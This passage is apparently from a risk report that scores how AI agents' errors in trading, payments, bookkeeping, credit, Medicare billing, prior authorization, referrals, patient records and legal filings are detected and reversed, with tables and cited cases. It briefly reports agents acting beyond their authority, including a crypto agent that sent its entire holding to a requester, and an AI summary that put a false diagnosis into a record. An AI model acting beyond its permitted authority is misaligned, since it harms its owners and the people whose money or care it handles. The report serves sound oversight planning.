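The usual remedy for a mistaken trade is an opposite trade, which is compensation rather than restoration. If an agent buys 9,000 shares too many at $40 and the firm sells them five minutes later at $39.90, the firm loses $900 before dealing costs. If nobody notices until the next day and the price has fallen by 3 percent, the loss is $10,800. If the price had risen instead, the firm would have made money, but on a risk it never chose to take. For a very large position, the firm's own selling pushes the price down, so the loss can grow faster than the number of shares.

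### Instant and wire payments

A business in the United States can send an urgent payment through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for wire transfers, or through the instant-payment networks RTP and FedNow. Payments on all three become final within seconds or minutes, and the sender has no right to reverse them.

On Fedwire, payment happens when the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. The official commentary in the US federal regulations (eCFR) describes the credit as "final and irrevocable when made". The regulations also mention 30 days for reporting payments that were unauthorised or that a bank executed wrongly, and one year for objecting to a debit. The 30-day period is therefore little help to a company whose bank did exactly what the company's agent ordered.

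RTP payments can't be cancelled, reversed or recalled either. *Payments Pulse* (2023), from The Clearing House, which runs the network, explains that the sender's bank can ask for the money back for any reason. The receiving bank normally has 10 banking days to answer and may refuse. The sender's bank can't ask again about the same payment.

FedNow allows a longer period for requesting a return. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the sender's bank should make the request within 60 calendar days of settlement, and the receiving bank can return all, part or none of the money. The receiving bank should reply by the end of the next business day, or within 10 business days if it needs to investigate. An assessor shouldn't enter 60 days as the reversal window, because the recipient can withdraw the money immediately and the receiving bank can refuse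 the request on the first day.

FedNow allows one kind of delay, in which the receiving bank accepts a payment but makes checks before posting it to the customer's account. If the bank then rejects the payment, it must return the money. The sender could get a misdirected payment back this way, but has no control over whether this happens.

The Atlanta Fed's *How Do You Say Irrevocable* (2023) argues that making payments final gives people certainty and reduces risk. A supplier, for example, can ship goods as soon as the money arrives. If buyers could take payments back for a week, suppliers would bear the cost of buyers' errors and would probably wait a week before shipping.

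If a recipient refuses to return the money, the sender may have to sue, as Citigroup did. Under New York law, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt can sometimes keep it if they had no notice of the mistake. Revlon did owe the lenders this money, and in February 2021 the trial judge let them keep it. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, holding that the loan wasn't yet due and that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. Citigroup might have lost if the loan had been due that day.

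For scoring, the window is zero and the residue is up to the full amount plus legal costs, even though many recipients will return the money.

Payment errors also tend to take longer to notice than trading errors, since an unpaid supplier may not complain until its invoice is overdue. If an agent pays the same invoice twice and the supplier does not report it, the error may go unnoticed until somebody compares the accounts. FedNow operates day and night, so an agent could make a series of wrong payments on Friday evening that no one sees until Monday.

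### Card and batch payments

Payroll, rent and many supplier payments in the United States go through the automated clearing house (ACH), which processes them in batches. ACH gives senders a short window to reverse a payment. The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days after the original payment settles, according to *Reversals and Enforcement* from Nacha, which writes the network's rules.

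If a payment settles on Monday 1 June, the reversal has to reach the receiving bank by Monday 8 June. A company that compares its books with its bank statement every day has time to act, but one that waits until 30 June is three weeks too late.

The window also covers only certain errors. The sender can reverse a duplicate payment, a wrong amount, a payment to the wrong recipient, a debit made too early, a credit made too late, and some payroll payments to departing staff. If an agent pays a genuine invoice for goods that never arrived, the recipient and amount are correct, so the company has no right to reverse the payment and has to try to recover the money from the supplier.

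Even a valid reversal may fail. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) says that the receiving bank doesn't have to process it and may return it if the account doesn't hold enough money. If an employee receives double pay on Friday and spends it all over the weekend, the reversal can't recover the money.

Letting an agent send reversals on its own would also be risky. An agent that misdiagnosed a payroll run and reversed it could create a second error larger than the first. The receiving bank can return an improper reversal, and it has up to 60 days to do so if the account belongs to a consumer. Nacha can treat wilful or reckless violations as egregious if they involve at least 500 entries, or several entries worth at least $500,000 in total. The fine for an egregious violation can reach $500,000.

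Consumers formally have more time. Regulation E is the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says the rule requires a bank to investigate an error if the customer reports it within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025). It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, if it provisionally credits the customer. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

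Probably none of this covers an agent's mistake, because the rule applies only to unauthorised or incorrect transfers. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, says a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The CBA, a trade association for US retail banks, likewise warns that consumers may have to bear the cost of their agents' mistakes. The transfer probably isn't "incorrect" either, since the bank paid the amount it was told to pay.

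This greatly affects the residue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limits on a consumer's loss from unauthorised transactions as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the consumer notifies the bank in time. If the law treats the agent's $3,000 purchase as authorised, the consumer could lose the full amount.

Goodwin notes that US law also lets a credit card holder dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This may help if the agent ordered a coat and the wrong one arrived, but it helps less if the agent booked a hotel for the wrong weekend, because the hotel provided what the agent booked. In such cases the reversal window is often the seller's cancellation period.

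Card networks are starting to write rules for agents, but the evidence about those rules is second-hand. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what an agent provider does and add no new way to dispute it. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. Both companies are vendors, so an assessor should read the networks' own terms before relying on either claim. If both claims are right, the same wrong purchase could be fully recoverable on one card and not on another.

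### Cryptocurrency transfers

A transfer on a public blockchain has no bank that could hold or return the money. Issuers of some tokens can freeze them, but otherwise only the recipient can send them back.

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and instructions to turn it into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. It began sending small amounts to people who asked. When one user asked for 4 SOL, worth roughly $300, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens.

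Pash traced the error to a crash. When the agent restarted, it still had its notes on how it behaved but had lost the conversation in which it had learned about its large holding. It bought a small number of tokens, checked its balance, assumed the whole balance came from the new purchase, and sent it all. The user's story may have been false, but the transfer still counts as an agent error because the user had asked for only 4 SOL.

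The agent soon admitted the mistake publicly, but by then nobody could undo it. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes, and SolanaFloor reports no repayment. The value of the agent's wallet later rose above $300,000, but the increase came from trading fees and renewed interest in the token, so it doesn't count as recovery.

The size of the loss is uncertain. SolanaFloor values the tokens at $441,000, while *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives roughly $250,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 for them, probably because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once. Pash might not have got much more, so $40,000 may be the best estimate of the loss at the time. Some traders suspected the transfer was a publicity stunt. The case is good evidence that such transfers can be permanent, but it doesn't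 show how often agents make them.

### Bookkeeping and credit decisions

Bookkeeping errors can last much longer than trading errors because reconciliation won't catch an entry that has the right amount but is in the wrong account. Suppose an agent records a $120,000 machine as a repair. The books match the bank statement, since both show a $120,000 payment. But the company should have spread the cost over the machine's ten-year life, so it has understated this year's profit by $108,000. An auditor may notice the error at the end of the year.

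Citigroup's $81 trillion credit is weak evidence that staff find bookkeeping errors quickly, because the amount was large enough to distort the bank's own balances. If the employee had typed $820 instead of $280, the error might have gone unnoticed until the customer checked the account.

As with a hidden flaw in code, the entry itself stays easy to correct, but its effects become harder to undo once the company sends its accounts to a lender or files its tax return. Amending the return takes work and may mean paying interest, and a bank that has already refused a loan because of the low profit may not reconsider.

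Credit decisions are even harder to score, and it matters whether the agent wrongly refuses or wrongly approves an application. If it wrongly refuses one, US law generally requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and to give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. An applicant whose income the agent misread might recognise the mistake from a reason such as "insufficient income", but many people will assume the decision was right. The lender can reopen the application, but by then someone else may have bought the house the applicant wanted.

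If the agent wrongly approves a loan, the borrower has no reason to complain, so the lender may not find out until payments stop, months or years later. Depending on the contract, the lender can usually withdraw the approval before paying out the money. After that, it has to collect the debt from someone who may be unable to repay it.

A systematic error in credit decisions is worse than its individual cases suggest. If an agent misreads one employer's payslips, each refused applicant sees only their own refusal, so the lender can find the pattern only by comparing many decisions. This is a good reason to audit refusals as well as defaults.

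### Agents in use and what regulators say

Payment companies have moved agent payments from demonstrations to live use. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that in March 2026 Mastercard and Santander completed what they described as Europe's first agent payment within a regulated bank. Visa expanded its agent payment programme worldwide in late April. Chargebacks911 warned that the industry hadn't settled how to assign liability or handle disputes, though the company sells dispute services and so benefits from this concern.

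A successful first payment shows that the technology works, but not how often it goes wrong. The networks don't appear to have published error rates, detection times or recovery rates for agent payments. Data on trading agents are no better, since even Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades in its sample of tool calls were real. The law is also unsettled. In the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), US congressman Bill Foster worries about whether there is enough legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong.

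Regulators mostly apply existing rules to agents. The SEC penalised Knight under a rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. The rule applies whether a person, an algorithm or an AI agent produced the order. Checking orders beforehand makes sense because it is rarely possible to cancel a trade.

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to require human involvement, how to log an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. Good logs would help staff trace an error to the agent sooner after noticing it. Knight's staff struggled to find the source of their error even after they knew something was wrong.

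The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as those that hold named senior managers responsible. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned that many firms might use similar models and react to events in the same way. A firm can normally undo its agent's mistaken purchase by selling the shares, but it wouldn't get a good price if fifty other firms' agents had made the same mistake and were selling too.

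None of these statements sets a maximum time for noticing an agent's error, so a firm has to choose its own. For ACH payments, the five-day window is an obvious upper limit.

### Scores for finance

The windows apply to the United States. Detection times are estimates for a firm with ordinary controls, and the confidence column lists them separately from the windows when the evidence for the two differs.

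| Action type | Usual detection route and time | Reversal window | Residue | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trade that breaches a limit or moves the price | Automatic alarm or trader, within minutes | None for most trades in normal hours; otherwise about 30 minutes, or until the next trading day in extraordinary cases | Price change and dealing costs | High for the window, medium for detection |
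| Small securities trade that breaches no limit | Client or periodic review, after days to months | Usually closed before anyone notices | Price change since the trade | High for the window, low for detection |
| Fedwire, RTP or FedNow payment | Reconciliation or the unpaid supplier, after a day to several weeks | None; the sender can only ask | Up to the full amount, plus legal costs | High for the window, low for detection |
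| ACH batch payment | Reconciliation or the recipient, after a day to a month | Five banking days after settlement, for listed errors only | Whatever the recipient has already withdrawn | High for the window, low for detection |
| Consumer card purchase | Cardholder, on delivery or from the statement, after days to weeks | 60 days after the statement for debit card errors, but possibly none for an agent's mistake; otherwise the seller's cancellation period | From a return fee to the full price | Low |
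| Cryptocurrency transfer | The agent or its owner, within minutes if someone watches the balance | None, unless the issuer can freeze the token | Usually the full value | Medium |
| Bookkeeping entry with a wrong amount | Reconciliation, within a day to a month | No fixed limit for the entry; until someone relies on it for its effects | Staff time, and any decisions based on the entry | Low |
| Bookkeeping entry in a wrong category | Audit, after months to a year or more | The same, so often closed for its effects | Wrong accounts or tax returns | Low |
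| Wrong refusal of credit | Applicant, within weeks, or nobody | No fixed limit for reopening the application | A lost purchase or a costlier loan | Low |
| Wrong approval of credit | Missed payments, after months or years | Usually until the lender pays out the money | Unpaid debt, and harm to the borrower | Low |

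## Scoring healthcare administration

A wrong medical claim is much like a wrong payment in finance because someone can repay the money, often years later. A wrong refusal or a lost referral needs a very different score because it can permanently harm a patient who never learns of the error.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. It concerns people, conventional software, a prediction tool, and a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to review requests for treatment, and none of it isolates errors by AI agents.

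### Billing codes and claims

After a visit, a clinic assigns standard codes to the diagnosis and treatment, and the insurer pays a set price for them. Suppose an agent codes ordinary visits as complex ones, adding $40 to the price of each. At 50 such visits a day, the clinic overcharges by $2,000 a day, or $500,000 over 250 working days. The insurer's software accepts the codes, and the clinic's books match its bank statement. Under Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people, patients usually pay a fifth of the price of a doctor's visit, so each patient pays $8 too much. Few will check the code.

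Official audits suggest that many improper payments get through ordinary checks. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, cites an estimate of $56.7 billion in improper Medicare payments for fiscal 2025. Of that, $28.8 billion was in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly. Another $23.7 billion was in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage, and the rest was in prescription drug plans. According to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS publishes FY 2025 improper payment figures* (2026), the rate was 6.55 percent in traditional Medicare, down from 7.66 percent a year earlier, and 6.09 percent in Medicare Advantage, up from 5.61 percent. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* puts the rate for skilled nursing facilities at 11.8 percent.

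An assessor shouldn't use the 6.55 percent improper payment rate as the error rate for a billing agent. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, includes underpayments and payments with too little information to judge whether they were proper, so a correct claim with a missing signature can count. The rate is also projected from a sample of claims, so it doesn't identify which payments outside the sample were wrong.

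Medicare allows years for correcting overpayments. Under federal regulations, its contractors can reopen a decision on a claim within one year for any reason, within four years for good cause, and at any time for fraud. Recovery auditors, private firms that earn a share of what they find, can generally look back three years. A provider that identifies an overpayment received in the previous six years must report and return it within 60 days, though it can suspend that deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates related overpayments in good faith.

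The 60 days are a deadline for the provider, not the reversal window. If the clinic in the example discovers the wrong codes after three years, it owes about $1.5 million, and it could face much larger penalties if it knowingly keeps the money.

The clinic has less time to correct codes that are too low. It normally has to submit a claim within a year of the treatment, and after a year it needs good cause to have a decision reopened. An agent that undercharges for three years may therefore cost the clinic money it can't get back. The clinic's own review is most likely to find such an error, because neither the insurer nor the patient loses money from it.

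Audits can take even longer than these periods suggest. In May 2025, CMS announced a plan to finish its remaining audits of Medicare Advantage payments for 2018 to 2024, some of which had gone about seven years without a completed audit. Repayment can still correct an error fairly well after that long if the provider has the money.

### Refusals of prior authorization

In prior authorization, a clinic's agent may leave out a scan that the insurer needs, or the insurer's agent may overlook one that the clinic sent. The patient gets a refusal in both cases.

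Refusals usually arrive quickly. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, found that the median response to an ordinary request took about one day in 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers have 72 hours to answer urgent requests and, since the start of 2026, seven days to answer ordinary ones. But a patient may not realize that a refusal was wrong, and may assume that the insurer applied its rules correctly or that the doctor asked for something unnecessary.

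The most complete figures are for 2024. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or providers appealed about one denial in nine, and most of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Six large Medicare Advantage insurers, 2025 | Traditional Medicare, fiscal 2022 |
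|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% | 27.6% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not published | 6.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 67% | 28.7% |

The first two columns don't show that denials rose in 2025. The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment instead of by requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and received 1.0 request per member, while Elevance denied 4.2 percent and received 3.0 per member. If the two had equal enrolment, their average denial rate would be 8.5 percent weighted by enrolment and about 6.4 percent weighted by requests.

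The traditional Medicare figures, which cover a short list of services such as non-emergency ambulance rides, show that a high success rate on appeal isn't inevitable. KFF notes that in Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial the insurer upholds on appeal, which may encourage insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal.

### What the successful appeals suggest

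People choose which denials to appeal, and a doctor is more likely to spend an hour on a strong case than on a weak one. So even if four out of five appealed denials were wrong, the share of wrong denials among the others may be lower.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, receives 100 appeals and reverses 80 of the denials. Perhaps only ten of the other 900 denials were wrong if doctors are good at recognising wrong denials, but about 720 were wrong if doctors appeal at random. The published figures would be the same in both cases. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, because the doctor may have added a missing document.

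The figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024 imply about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If the unappealed denials had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 2.9 million errors would have gone undiscovered.

A random sample gives a much lower estimate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Of the sampled denials, 13 percent were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong. Even if every successful appeal that year corrected a wrong denial, roughly 150,000 wrong denials would have remained. The true number could be quite different, because the sample is old and insurers have since changed their practices, but the sample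 is better evidence than the reversal rate alone.

Some evidence suggests that people leave some strong cases unappealed. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and more than 80 percent of appeals still succeeded every year. If the extra appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have fallen. A 2018 report by the inspector general found a similar pattern in 2014 to 2016, when patients and providers appealed only about 1 percent of denials of care and payment, and insurers reversed 75 percent of the denials appealed.

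An insurer that wants to know its agent's error rate should have clinicians review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. The review would also find patients who could still benefit from the treatment they were refused.

### When an appeal comes too late

A Medicare Advantage member normally has 65 days to appeal, counted from the date on the notice. The insurer then has up to 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about future treatment, or 72 hours for an urgent one. If the insurer takes seven days to refuse a request, the patient appeals ten days later, and the insurer uses its full 30 days, the patient gets an answer 47 days after the request.

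A 47-day delay may do little harm if the request was for a replacement wheelchair and the old one still works. For a patient who needs rehabilitation straight after a stroke, it may take up much of the period when treatment would have helped most. The assessor should therefore record both when the treatment stops being useful and when the right to appeal ends, and use the earlier date.

Wrong approvals are harder to notice because the patient gets the treatment and the provider gets paid. Once a Medicare Advantage insurer approves care in advance, the rules generally stop it from later refusing to pay on the grounds that the care wasn't medically necessary. The harm is usually financial, but an unnecessary operation also exposes the patient to surgical risks.

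### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over automated refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool isn't an agent in the sense used here, but the dispute shows how hard it can be to establish what part software played in a decision.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool to deny care, although the company's insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth disputes this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

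InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a claim by the news outlet STAT that managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. If true, employees may have formally made the decisions but had little freedom to disagree.

The original complaint alleged an error rate of more than 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. This estimate has the same selection problem as the KFF figures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also refers to a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong or that the tool caused them.

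The court hasn't decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith are going ahead, and in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

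By then, four years will have passed since the lawsuit began. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, names the estates of several patients among the plaintiffs. Whatever caused those deaths, a court can now award the estates only money, so a lawsuit counts as compensation, not as a way to reverse a refusal.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

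WISeR is a pilot that brings AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, it applies to services from 15 January 2026. These include steroid injections for back pain and certain nerve stimulators. Each state has its own contractor. The pilot could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

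The contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records of the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

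The clearest evidence so far is about delay. Contractors have three days to answer an ordinary request and two to answer an urgent one, according to Senate Finance Committee (2026) background material. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. In early February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It later told the Arizona contractor, Zyter, that no decision letters had gone out. Both companies blamed launch problems and said they had fixed most or all of them.

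Hospitals saw the effects too. Hanson reports an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from patients and doctors. In the feedback EFF published, providers in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited.

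Most of these are organisational failures, not errors of judgement by an AI. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. But an agent that sends decision letters could cause the same delay by failing to send them, and a company that counts only wrong decisions wouldn't notice.

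It is less clear how many of the refusals were wrong. EFF says two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo's later article gives 5,944 for two contractors over the same length of time, so the safest figure is "thousands". According to Healthcare Dive, EFF's lawsuit cites The Washington Post for the claim that 62 percent of requests in Texas succeeded at first and 84 percent after a person reviewed them. If so, more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded. That could mean the AI was often wrong, or that doctors sent more information.

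A fall in treatment doesn't show whether the avoided care was wasteful either. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA. In the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22 percent, compared with 4 percent elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out barely changed, so the pilot probably caused much of the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the study couldn't establish whether the avoided treatments would have been wasteful.

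Refusals are also hard to reverse. A provider can resubmit the request, which takes time. It can appeal only after treating the patient and submitting a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026). If the provider won't risk treating without payment, the patient may have no appeal. An assessor should therefore treat resubmission as the available remedy, and count the appeal only if the provider is willing to take that risk.

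These arrangements may not last. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. The stopgap law that funds the pilot also expires on 11 December 2026.

### Referrals and appointments

A refusal at least produces a letter in most cases, whereas a patient whose referral goes missing may hear nothing.

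Suppose an agent sends 200 referrals a week and 1 percent go to a clinic that has closed. If patients normally wait ten weeks for an appointment, the first affected patient may not ask about the delay until then, when another 20 or so referrals will have gone to the closed clinic. The referring clinic could find most of these errors after about a week, without relying on the agent to notice them, by listing every referral the specialist's office hasn't acknowledged by then.

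A British case from before generative AI shows how long such errors can last. NHS Shared Business Services, a company part-owned by the UK health department, was responsible for redirecting misaddressed medical letters in parts of England. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported in 2017 that about 709,000 items, including test results and treatment plans, had piled up undelivered between 2011 and 2016.

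Someone at the company knew in January 2014 that the backlog could put patients at risk, but the company didn't tell the government and NHS England until March 2016. By then the oldest items had waited about five years. An assessor should ask how a worker who notices a problem would reach someone with the power to fix it.

By May 2017, reviewers had identified 1,788 cases of possible harm but hadn't confirmed actual harm in any of them. This is somewhat reassuring, since many of the letters were probably routine or had reached the doctor by another route. But the review had taken more than a year to get that far. Delivering an old letter takes minutes, but a doctor may have to read the patient's whole file to find out what effect its absence had.

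An approval gate can create the same problem. In 2023, the BBC reported that Newcastle's hospitals had failed to send about 24,000 letters, some dating from 2018. Many had been waiting for a senior doctor's signature in a computer folder that few staff knew about. If an agent drafts referrals for a person to approve, the clinic should have an alarm for drafts that nobody has opened.

Appointment errors are usually less serious. If an agent books the wrong day, the patient will often notice from the confirmation message. But if it cancels an appointment without telling the patient, the patient finds out on arrival, and the next free slot may be months away.

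### Entries in patient records

Fortune reported in July 2025 that a London patient who had never had diabetes was invited to diabetic eye screening. Anima Health's AI tool, Annie, had produced a summary for the patient's record with a false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The summary also described suspected heart disease, when the patient actually had tonsillitis, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

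The medical practice blamed human error, saying an employee had noticed the mistakes but saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The case is therefore closer to a failed check than to an agent acting alone. It also shows that detection can depend on luck, because the false diagnosis happened to trigger a letter that made no sense to a healthy person. If it had only changed an insurance quote, the patient might not have known why.

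An omission can be harder to find than a false addition. Suppose an agent merges two copies of a patient's file and drops a penicillin allergy. The merged file looks normal, and nothing happens until a doctor prescribes penicillin, perhaps years later. A pharmacist or the patient may catch the error then, but if neither does, the first sign may be a severe reaction.

Correcting the entry is easy if someone has kept the earlier version. In the United States, patients can ask for a correction under the HIPAA privacy rules, and the provider normally has 60 days to act, with one possible 30-day extension. The provider can add the correction to the record without deleting the original entry. It must make reasonable efforts to inform anyone it knows may have relied on the false information to the patient's detriment. Other hospitals and insurers may hold copies, so restoring one file is only part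 of the work.

### Where a person already has to decide

Several rules already require a person to decide before an insurer refuses to cover care. Federal regulations require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make such decisions for the health plans it covers. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in WISeR, a licensed clinician must sign off before a contractor denies a request.

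These rules sensibly require a person to approve refusals, since a wrong refusal can do more lasting damage than a wrong approval, but they don't ensure that the person reads the file. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process. An assessor should check how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, though a low rate of disagreement could also mean that the software is good.

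The rules also apply only to refusals, not delays. If an agent leaves a request in a queue for 83 days, no clinician has to look at it, because the agent hasn't refused it. The rules don't require a person to approve each billing code, referral or change to a record, so a clinic has to decide for itself where a person should check those.

### Scores for healthcare administration

The windows apply to the United States, and the detection times are estimates for an organisation with ordinary controls. The residue column includes bodily harm, which has to be weighed separately from financial loss in the final ranking.

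| Action type | Usual detection route and time | Reversal window | Residue | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare claim with too high a code | Internal or outside audit, after months to years | One year for any reason, four for good cause; the provider must return overpayments it finds from the last six years | Staff time, patients' overpayments and possible penalties | High for the window, low for detection |
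| Medicare claim with too low a code | The provider's own review, after months, or nobody | Usually one year, or four for good cause | The provider's lost income | High for the window, low for detection |
| Authorization request with missing documents | The insurer's refusal or query, within days | Until the treatment stops being useful | Delay, and any harm during it | Medium |
| Wrong refusal of authorization | Patient or doctor, within days to weeks, or nobody | 65 days to appeal in Medicare Advantage; in WISeR, resubmission, or appeal after treatment; less if the treatment is urgent | Pain, lasting decline or abandoned treatment | High for the appeal rules, low for detection |
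| Wrong approval of authorization | Audit, after months, or nobody | Usually until the treatment | The cost, and the risks of unnecessary treatment | Low for detection, medium for the window |
| Lost or misdirected referral | The patient, after weeks or months; in a large backlog, possibly years | No fixed limit for resending; for the patient's health, until the delay does lasting damage | Lost time and possibly permanent harm | Medium for long delays, low for typical ones |
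| Wrong or cancelled appointment | The patient, from the confirmation or on the day | Until the appointment, if another slot is free | A further wait | Low |
| False entry in a patient record | The patient or a clinician, at the next letter or visit, possibly after years | No fixed limit for the entry; none for decisions already based on it | Copies elsewhere, and unnecessary tests or treatment | Low |
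| Missing entry in a patient record | A clinician who looks for it, or an injury, possibly after years | Until someone relies on the incomplete record | From none to permanent injury | Low |

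## Scoring legal filing

A court filing goes straight to an opponent who has a reason to look for mistakes, so many legal errors come to light within weeks. A patient, by contrast, may never learn that a referral went missing. Whether anyone can undo a legal error depends mostly on what has happened by the time it is found. A lawyer can replace a bad brief, but a court may refuse to cancel an order it has already made, and a missed deadline can end the case.

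### Counting invented citations

The best-documented error is citing a case that doesn't exist. The French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's database includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had made up, usually citations. It also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out filings that nobody challenged, so it can't provide an error rate. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction.

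Most of the entries aren't agent errors, because a person filed the AI's output. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, 885 involved people without a lawyer. No published case seems to involve an agent that filed a document by itself. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes what may be the closest example, a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT induced a former employee to bring a frivolous case. Even there, a person filed the documents. But agents may already be filing unnoticed, because the court's docket would attribute anything an agent filed with a lawyer's login to the lawyer.

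The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. Reports from earlier in the year were less encouraging. In February, Elrod (2026), the chief judge of a US appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was getting worse. National Magazine reported that Canadian courts had flagged invented citations in 80 decisions in 2025 and another 51 by mid-April 2026.

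Charlotin's figures are more recent and should count for more, though his counts for the latest quarters may still rise as he finds more decisions. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Elrod notes that many are now false quotations attributed to real cases, which a reader can't detect just by checking that the case exists.

### Why opponents and judges find errors

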